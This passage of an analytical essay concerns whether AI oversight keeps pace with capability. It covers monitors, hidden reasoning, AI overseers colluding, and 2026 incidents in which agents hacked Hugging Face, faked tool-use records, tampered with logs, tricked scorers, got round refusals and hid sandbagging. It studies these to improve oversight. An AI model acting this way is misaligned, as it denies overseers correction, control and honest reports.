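A misaligned AI may find it harder to disguise its internal activity than its writing. EleutherAI gives internal activity as an example of something monitors can read but uncooperative AIs can't easily control. But a detector trained on known kinds of misconduct may miss a new kind. Developers may also have to build new detectors when the next model represents its concepts differently. Soares expects those concepts to become hardest to read just when capabilities jump.

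OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a detection rate for the detectors, so it doesn't show how far they raise the line.

### Automated alignment research

A company could improve oversight faster if AIs did some of the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. If later agents could use such methods to supervise their successors, each improvement in oversight could help produce the next.

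In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a broader experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. The agents could see and build on one another's results. Methods that significantly worsened the model's general abilities didn't count.

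The researchers scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, much as in a sandwiching experiment. For each failure, they combined the shares from three to five tests using a geometric mean. A method scored zero if it left any one of the tests unimproved, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing a single test.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

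Anthropic also gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is an encouraging sign that weaker AIs can help align stronger ones, though Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

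These methods mainly reduce the chance that a model attempts something harmful (m in the formula for risk). They don't make an overseer better at catching an attempt, so they lower the risk without necessarily moving an overseer-relative threshold. Methods for supervising stronger models, like those Wen and colleagues studied, could move the threshold more directly.

The agents also depended on good tests. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which they distinguished from harder tasks such as scalable oversight itself. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. If a misaligned model can pass every available test, an automated researcher has no score that reveals the problem.

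It's also unclear how long the gains could continue. The agents mostly refined known methods, and 98% of their proposals for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues rejected familiar methods, the agents proposed more novel ones, some of which performed better. But the experiment doesn't show that one round of automated research makes the next more productive, as compounding improvement would require.

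### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A model can become harder to oversee if it does more of its reasoning without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it can run information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. These extra steps produce no text for a monitor to read.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that studies have found models with this design can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A company could therefore adopt the design to save money and, as a side effect, make its monitors less effective. This would lower the danger threshold without making the model more capable.

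OpenAI says it has limited the use of recurrent depth in Astra to keep the model's reasoning readable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but attributed this to reasons unrelated to architecture. One reason, Tech Brew reports, is that models have become better at manipulating how they express their thoughts.

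The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation between tokens, as extra layers in a larger model would. Running 32 layers twice takes about as many sequential steps as running 64 layers once.

But a company may be able to increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that the current limit could be a setting that OpenAI, or a competitor with a similar model, could turn up. Whether this would be worthwhile is uncertain. One small research model could use 64 loops, but a larger and more recent one uses only two, according to the AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

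Rough estimates in the same post suggest that even a modest increase in depth could matter. In one set of experiments without written reasoning, a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to solve problems twice as long. At that rate, doubling the layers would let it solve problems about six times as long. By another estimate, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors. The 1.3 figure is uncertain, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

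A model might need only a short unwritten plan to hide the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident faked some of the records of their tool use, which made the post's author more worried about hidden reasoning. A model that planned such a fake without writing the plan down could then do the rest of its thinking in the faked record, unobserved. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Greater depth could make evasion possible on more tasks.

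Some experts worry more about the precedent than about Astra itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies, described reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect misconduct. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the dispute over Astra had signed the paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

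### More work than anyone can review

The line can also fall because an AI produces more work, even if each piece is as easy to check as before. If overseers review a share r of the work and catch a share d of the misconduct they review, the chance that they miss a given case is

q = 1 − r × d.

Reviewers who read half of the work and catch 90% of the misconduct in it miss 55% overall. If the volume grows fivefold and they read the same amount as before, they miss 91%. If the volume doubles every year, a tool that makes them ten times as fast offsets only about three years of growth, because the speedup happens once while the volume keeps growing.

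OpenAI's October manuscripts strained the capacity of expert reviewers. The manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If a specialist needed 30 hours to check each group, checking them all would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

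The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the list of summaries, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialism and thought only seven were relevant, Infobae reports. Some manuscripts were also hard to read. According to Melissa Lee of Monash University, a colleague couldn't understand the one about one of his favourite problems, so more reviewers might not have been enough.

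Another mathematician, Alex Townsend, said OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs. This would have let people concentrate on whether the theorems were important and correctly stated. It wouldn't have reduced the number of unverified proofs that somebody eventually has to read.

Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with their research agents, which produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A second AI then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two didn't match. This makes human review faster, but people who read only the paper have to trust the AI that checked it.

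### AI overseers

AI overseers can read far more than people can, and a company can upgrade them whenever it trains a better model. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will let its safeguards scale with capability. In the race between overseer and AI, an overseer upgraded this way would gain about as many points a year as the AI it watches, if the improvements help both roles equally.

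But an overseer that improves with the AI may also share its faults. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents and their monitors were all versions of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic knew that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers or selecting favourable results, so it had Opus 4.8 review about 1,600 transcripts. The monitor found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). If it missed as many as it found, the true rate would be almost 5%.

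Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat. It warns that this may not be true of future models. Even if the reasoning is readable, two copies of a model might both regard the same improper shortcut as legitimate.

Deliberate disloyalty would be worse. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of misconduct when it is honest, but there is a 2% chance that it is secretly helping the AI it watches and will report nothing. The overall chance of a miss is

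q = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05,

or about 6.9%. If an upgrade cuts the honest monitor's misses to 0.1%, the total is still about 2.1%. A company with a limit of 1% would therefore have to become more confident in the monitor's honesty, however skilled the monitor is.

The 2% figure must also hold when the working AI is misaligned. If the monitor is a copy of the working AI, whatever made one scheme may well have made the other scheme too, so the monitor's chance of disloyalty in those cases could be close to 100%. An older model is often easier to trust because the company has had longer to study it, but it will fall behind newer models if the company never replaces it.

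### Deferring to AI

At some point, people may be unable to check enough of what AIs do to stay in control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses deferring to AIs at that point, which means letting them do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood thinks it would be safest to defer to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, implement its results and plan strategy.

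The main argument for using weaker AIs is that they are less likely to be schemers, and less able to seize power if they are. They are also easier to oversee on a given task, so developers have a better chance of training them to do honest work on questions that people can't fully check. Extra capability may not be worth the risk, because AIs at the level of top human experts could already work perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people.

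Redwood Research hopes that these first AIs would make their successors more trustworthy. They would need to be aligned and wise enough to notice and correct their own weaknesses, while staying open to correction by people. Each generation would then pass on and improve these qualities. These improvements would compound, as in the race, but if the first AIs were misaligned or had poor judgement, their flaws could compound instead.

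Full deference gives up the protection that an overseer-relative threshold is meant to provide. Redwood defines full deference as a state in which people don't have control, so they would be in trouble if the AIs were seriously misaligned. Safety then depends on the AIs' alignment and judgement. Redwood mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem and assumes that the AIs behave in tests as they would elsewhere. Its argument is therefore about which AIs to trust once a company has dealt with those dangers, and doesn't show that a company can deal with them.

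The best level of capability is also uncertain. AIs that are too weak might make poor strategic choices or fail to protect people from a competitor's more dangerous AI. Redwood suggests that people could keep making the decisions the AIs handle badly and defer to the AIs only on the rest. It also acknowledges that more capable AIs might be better at safety work. If so, a company would have to weigh that benefit against the greater risk of scheming.

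Redwood says that deferring to AIs in a rush would pose huge risks even under its preferred approach, and that gaining more time for safety work would be much better. If the first AIs were good enough and the company had a lead of perhaps a month over competitors and other threats, Redwood tentatively puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks at more than 90%. This estimate excludes the chance that the company chooses AIs that aren't good enough.

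### EleutherAI's model of detection and repair

EleutherAI has a mathematical model of what happens as AIs do more of the work of building future AIs. It divides this work into cooperative work, which supports human oversight, and uncooperative work, which makes later AIs harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce more of the same in the next generation. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

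Overseers first have to detect misbehaviour and then fix its cause. Suppose b measures the misbehaviour they have detected but not fixed, s what they have fixed, and e what escapes them. The shares they have detected and fixed are

detected = (b + s) / (b + s + e),

fixed = s / (b + s + e).

EleutherAI guesses that overseers currently detect about half of all misbehaviour. It estimates that developers have fixed about 56% of what they detect, based on the rate at which known problems declined in Anthropic's models. Together, these figures imply that developers have fixed about 28% of all misbehaviour (0.5 × 0.56).

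A simplified calculation shows how uncooperative work can grow from one generation of AIs to the next. Suppose AIs do all the work and 5 units out of 100 are uncooperative. Those 5 carry over to the next generation, and 6.2% of the other 95 go wrong by accident, adding 5.9 units. Fixes stop 28% of the resulting 10.9 units, leaving about 7.8. People still do most of the work today, so uncooperative AIs have less influence on the next generation than this calculation assumes. Their influence grows as AIs do more of the work, and they also put effort into evading detection.

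Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work eventually settles at about 25% of the total, above the 10% it treats as high risk. Either about three times as much monitoring or fixing detected problems about six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Even extremely fast fixing would leave about 8%, because developers can't fix problems that nobody has detected.

These results agree with the race example. Changing the initial share of uncooperative work doesn't affect the final share, but permanently changing the rate of monitoring or repair does. A thorough clean-up of today's AIs would therefore lower the share only temporarily. The model also has no single moment when people hand over control. In the central case, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AIs start to contribute as much as people, if progress continues at the assumed rate.

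The numbers are much less certain than the equations make them seem. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later AIs, but says this isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, uncooperative work would settle at about 1.5%. EleutherAI also assumes that overseers never mistake cooperative work for misconduct and that the leakage rate stays constant. If alignment gets harder as AIs become more capable, leakage could rise and make the result worse.

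EleutherAI ran simulations with different values for its uncertain estimates, and 35% of the simulated futures ended well. Among futures in which detected misbehaviour was no higher than today when AIs first contributed as much as people, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. But every future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, even though their rates of detected misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of each other. A low rate of detected misbehaviour could mean that AIs are behaving well or that overseers are missing more.

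To help tell these apart, EleutherAI recommends that companies preserve old models, the settings in which they worked and the audits used on them. If each new audit finds more misconduct in the same model, the earlier overseers were missing a lot. If new audits stop finding more, the audits so far may have found most of it, although a sufficiently skilled deceiver could produce the same pattern.

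## What can evidence from present models show about AI that outmatches its overseers?

Experiments on present models can show how oversight gets worse as overseers get weaker, and they can expose models that misbehave carelessly. They provide much weaker evidence about how a model would behave if it detected that nobody could catch it. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a test, so most reassuring results come from tasks that somebody could still check. A model may behave well on these tasks because it is aligned, or because it would gain nothing by misbehaving.

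Cotra describes two hypothetical results that would fit either explanation. In one, developers count how many carefully chosen examples a model needs before it passes a safety test. A model with 10 billion parameters might need tens of thousands, one with 100 billion might need 1,000, and one with 10 trillion only about three. In the other, developers train models not to manipulate users and find that the larger ones also stop putting bugs into code.

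Both trends would appear if larger models were naturally easier to make safe, but also if they were quicker to work out what their developers wanted to see. In the second case, a model would cooperate while people were in control, so the trends would continue until overseers could no longer check or stop the model, and then break down.

### Can anyone refute the relative claim?

The same ambiguity can protect the relative view of danger from criticism. Suppose someone claims that alignment breaks once an AI outmatches its overseers. If a model behaves well, they can say it hasn't outmatched its overseers yet, and if it gets away with misconduct, they can say it has. Results can't support a claim defended this way, because no result could count against it.

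The definition of an overseer-relative threshold doesn't have this problem, because it sets a limit on q, the chance that the overseer misses misconduct, and a definition isn't a claim that evidence could refute. Researchers do need to test whether q depends on the capability gap in a way that would let a company predict one from the other.

To test this, researchers have to choose a measure of the gap between the AI and its overseer before they see any results. They could use the difference between their scores on a separate set of oversight tasks. They then weaken the overseer, for example by giving it less time or information, and keep a record, hidden from the overseer, of which pieces of work contain planted misconduct.

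Suppose researchers pair two AIs with two overseers:

| | Overseer scores 40 | Overseer scores 60 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 50 | AI 10 points ahead | AI 10 points behind |
| AI scores 70 | AI 30 points ahead | AI 10 points ahead |

If only the gap matters, the overseers should miss the same share of misconduct in both cases where the AI is 10 points ahead, even though one AI is much more capable than the other. If only the AI's capability matters, changing the overseer should make no difference, so the two results for each AI should match. If the overseers miss 20% of misconduct in one of the 10-point cases and 60% in the other, this measure of the gap can't predict by itself how much they miss, and redefining the gap afterward wouldn't change that.

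OpenAI found that stronger monitors generally did better with the same agent, so the success of oversight can't depend only on the AI's capability. In Xu's experiment, monitors' shortfalls had no detectable link to their capability, so it can't depend only on a gap in general capability either. Engels and colleagues varied both the AI and the overseer, but calculated their ratings from the same games the ratings were meant to explain. A stricter test would be to fix the ratings first and then use them to predict the results of new games.

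### What a weakened overseer leaves out

Like people overseeing AI that outmatches them, a weakened overseer lacks skill, time or information it needs, may have to rely on the AI's own account, and can't tell how many mistakes it is making. If researchers also train the AI on the overseer's grades, they can see whether it learns to exploit the overseer's mistakes, as the small model trained by Anwar and colleagues did.

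Experimenters can plant only misconduct that somebody has thought of, but an AI more capable than every available expert might do harm in ways that nobody would think to test. Lowering the overseer's score from 60 to 40 is therefore different from raising the AI's score from 70 to 90, although both changes widen the gap by 20 points.

Laboratory experiments with a weak overseer also leave a stronger overseer in place. If an AI suspects that experts will review its work later, it has a reason to behave well even when its immediate overseer is weak. In Cotra's coding example, a model that knew how good the company's best review was would pass every test the company could run. Cotra thinks such a model would mainly keep track of how much power people have over it, which these experiments don't change.

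To narrow the uncertainty, Cotra suggests running the same tests on models with little situational awareness, which are unlikely to be behaving well for strategic reasons, and making pessimistic assumptions about how more aware models might differ. Researchers could also study a model's internal activity, and test whether the model is capable of the reasoning that strategic good behavior would require. Phuong and colleagues tested for this capability in 2025 and found that their models lacked it.

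### Evolution as evidence

No experiment can fully reproduce an AI that outmatches everyone, so some researchers look for evidence elsewhere. Soares bases much of his case for a sharp left turn on human evolution. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution provides no evidence for such a turn.

In Pope's account, human abilities grew suddenly because culture removed an unusual bottleneck. Animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on almost nothing except their genes. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned. A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes one step. Pope calculates that even if culture kept only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

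AI developers have no similar bottleneck to remove. They spend most of their computing power on training large models directly, whereas evolution in effect trained billions of learners whose knowledge was lost when they died. Pope therefore sees no huge untapped source of capability that an AI could suddenly start using.

Pope also rejects Soares's lesson about goals. Soares treats humans as a system that behaved as intended in its original environment and differently in a new one. Pope replies that every human brain learns from scratch, so people today are more like a new model trained on different data than an old model in a new situation.

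Pope still thinks AI could progress very quickly, for instance if AIs sped up AI research or gathered their own training data. But he expects people to be able to experiment along the way. He also expects alignment techniques to keep working. He lists eight of them alongside eleven technical advances, and foresees no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. He made the list in 2023, when none of the techniques had been tried on an AI that its developers couldn't check. If Pope is right about evolution, Soares loses his main analogy, but that isn't evidence that AIs will stay aligned.

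Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to reconcile the two sides. Optimists point out that knowing what people want is easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still object to making one, so an AI could learn people's preferences about things that nobody can yet do. Pessimists reply that if an AI keeps learning by itself, it will discover new ideas and options, which may cause it to lose its good intentions.

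Byrnes thinks much depends on whether people take part in discovery, which involves producing ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them indefinitely. When people use an AI as a tool, they do much of the selecting and building, so they can work out what they want at each step. An AI that did all of this alone could move far beyond the situations in which anyone had checked its behaviour.

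Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer who gives early humans drives such as hunger and curiosity, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and returns to find video games and birth control. He accepts that people could supervise AIs much more closely, but he doubts that they will stay involved in every step.

His account fits the relative view, but it makes autonomy as important as the capability gap. A moderately capable AI that works alone for a month could be more dangerous than a stronger one that needs approval for every step.

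Byrnes equates the sharp left turn with the transition to open-ended learning without people. He thinks this hasn't happened yet, so he argues that observing today's models can't settle the dispute. One reply is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct problems as they arise, though this works only for problems they can still detect.

In 2025, Byrnes thought that public models had no significant ability to select ideas and build on them indefinitely. That is less clear now, because OpenAI's agents left notes for one another and built on one another's findings before and during the Hugging Face incident.

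### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are evidence from outside planned experiments. When a company discovers misconduct late, the AI may have deceived its overseers, nobody may have been looking, or somebody may have seen a warning and misjudged it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until 20 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only after an internal alert on 19 July.

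There had been earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI says an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

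OpenAI's overseers had therefore noticed the problem and identified its source more than once, but underestimated it. A more capable monitor might have made little difference if staff had still let the tests continue. A rule that any unauthorised internet access ends a test might have helped more. OpenAI had also run the tests without monitors for misaligned conduct and deliberately switched off other safeguards.

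Staff may also have had too much to watch. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reports that OpenAI struggled to monitor many fast-moving tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides better evidence of attempted deception. For the investigation, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents spent days trying to trick the test's automated scorer into accepting cheats and also tried to tamper with logs.

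This deception was aimed at an evaluator, but the evaluator was a scoring program, which is a much weaker overseer than a person who reads the records. The deception also would not explain why staff let a test continue after an alert.

The clearest sign of an overseer being misled came from METR's investigation, which used AI models similar to the ones in the incident to analyse what the agents had done. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous". The models misjudged the agents' conduct even though they had access to the records. But this is Wijk's impression, not a measured error rate, and the human researchers noticed the problem. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the week of the attack, so METR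 couldn't examine the earlier warnings in the same depth.

The delay was longer in another case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later. Such a long delay shows that oversight failed, but doesn't by itself show that the agent hid what it had done.

METR has also collected 44 incidents in which agents from leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some of these agents tried to hide what they had done. This shows that present models sometimes try to deceive their overseers, but not how often they succeed, because METR could count only the incidents that somebody discovered. METR wants future investigations to examine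 whether agents took steps to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure the AI's side of the capability gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. An evaluator who mistook the cheating for honest success could overestimate the model's time horizon by a factor of about 25.

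METR could give this range only because it had caught the model cheating, so the figures aren't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol outmatched its evaluators. But they do weaken the claim that absolute thresholds don't depend on overseers, because a capability score is only as reliable as the evaluator's ability to recognise a genuine success. Researchers who want to choose a measure of the gap between models and overseers in advance also have to decide how to count cheating.

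### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness makes good results harder to interpret, because a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is misaligned. An aligned model passes every test. A misaligned one misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises a share a of all tests, it passes five independent tests with probability

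[(1 + a)/2]⁵.

If the model passes all five tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 20% to 0.8%, assuming a misaligned model would never recognise a test. The chance falls only to 5.6% if a misaligned model would recognise half of them, and to 16% if it would recognise nine in ten. If it would recognise every test, the chance stays at 20%.

When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

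OpenAI gives more weight to a test of how realistic the replays were. Sol saw a real run and a simulated one by Astra, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra might be better than Sol at detecting that a task is simulated.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed it in 50.6% of samples. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra showed evaluation awareness and Apollo had only three days to test it.

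Evaluation awareness can also weaken evidence of misconduct. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where it appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognized that the targets weren't real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But a model that mistakes a real environment for a test can still do real damage. AISI points out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted tasks in real incidents.

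### Are Astra's alignment scores reassuring?

Astra has better alignment scores than Sol but is harder to monitor, and researchers disagree about whether the scores are reassuring. Several of the improvements are in Astra's actions, so less readable reasoning can't easily explain them. In one test, a reviewing model refused permission for an action, and Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, whereas Astra never did. In another, a warning or an access restriction blocked the models, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra. In simulated workplaces without a policy on when to ask for approval, the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

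Greenblatt doubts the evidence for better alignment, although he guesses that Astra is more aligned than Sol. He says the results would also fit a model that optimizes for its score just as strongly but predicts that graders will catch more kinds of cheating. Training a model not to use the tricks developers have detected may stop those tricks without making the model any better aligned with what its users want. Greenblatt therefore isn't encouraged when one kind of misconduct falls from a high rate to almost zero.

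Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replies that the improvements came from general techniques that OpenAI began developing long before the Hugging Face incident. He says the test modelled on that incident was unlike anything in Astra's training, and that Astra also improved in a wide range of other situations. He agrees that evaluation awareness is a real problem for measuring alignment. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added to its system card that Astra's lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that it is reliable elsewhere.

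Astra's misconduct disappeared mainly in tests with a clear prohibition or an obvious target, while in more ambiguous situations it became less common. Greenblatt's explanation predicts this pattern, because obvious violations are the easiest to catch. But a model that had sincerely learned to respect rules would also follow clear rules more reliably than vague ones. AISI's results improved sharply when the instructions were more explicit, which also fits both explanations.

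Even if Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, its overseers may miss more cases of misconduct. Suppose that all the serious flags in the replayed tasks, 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, were correct and that the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misconduct. Sol then had about 81 cases, of which the monitor missed about eight. If the monitor caught only 70% of Astra's misconduct, Astra had about 49 cases, of which the monitor missed about 15. In this example, the monitor misses more cases for Astra than for Sol whenever it catches less than about 81% of Astra's misconduct.

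OpenAI says that many severe kinds of misconduct by Astra would be clear from its actions, without reading its reasoning. Deliberately poor work on safety research is harder to recognise, because it can look like an honest mistake. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to, but OpenAI found that when Astra was instructed to underperform, it could do so undetected.

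The scores are therefore a good reason to expect less trouble from Astra in work that people can check, but not to monitor it less or trust it with work that nobody can check.

A better test would keep the rules equally clear and vary the apparent chance that Astra will be caught. If Astra broke the rules more often when its overseer looked weak, that would support Greenblatt's explanation. If its behaviour didn't change, that would be better evidence of alignment than the present scores, provided Astra believed the overseer was weak. Greenblatt also wants OpenAI to publish more about its training methods and let outside researchers review them, because training that directly penalised the misconduct in these tests would make good scores less informative.
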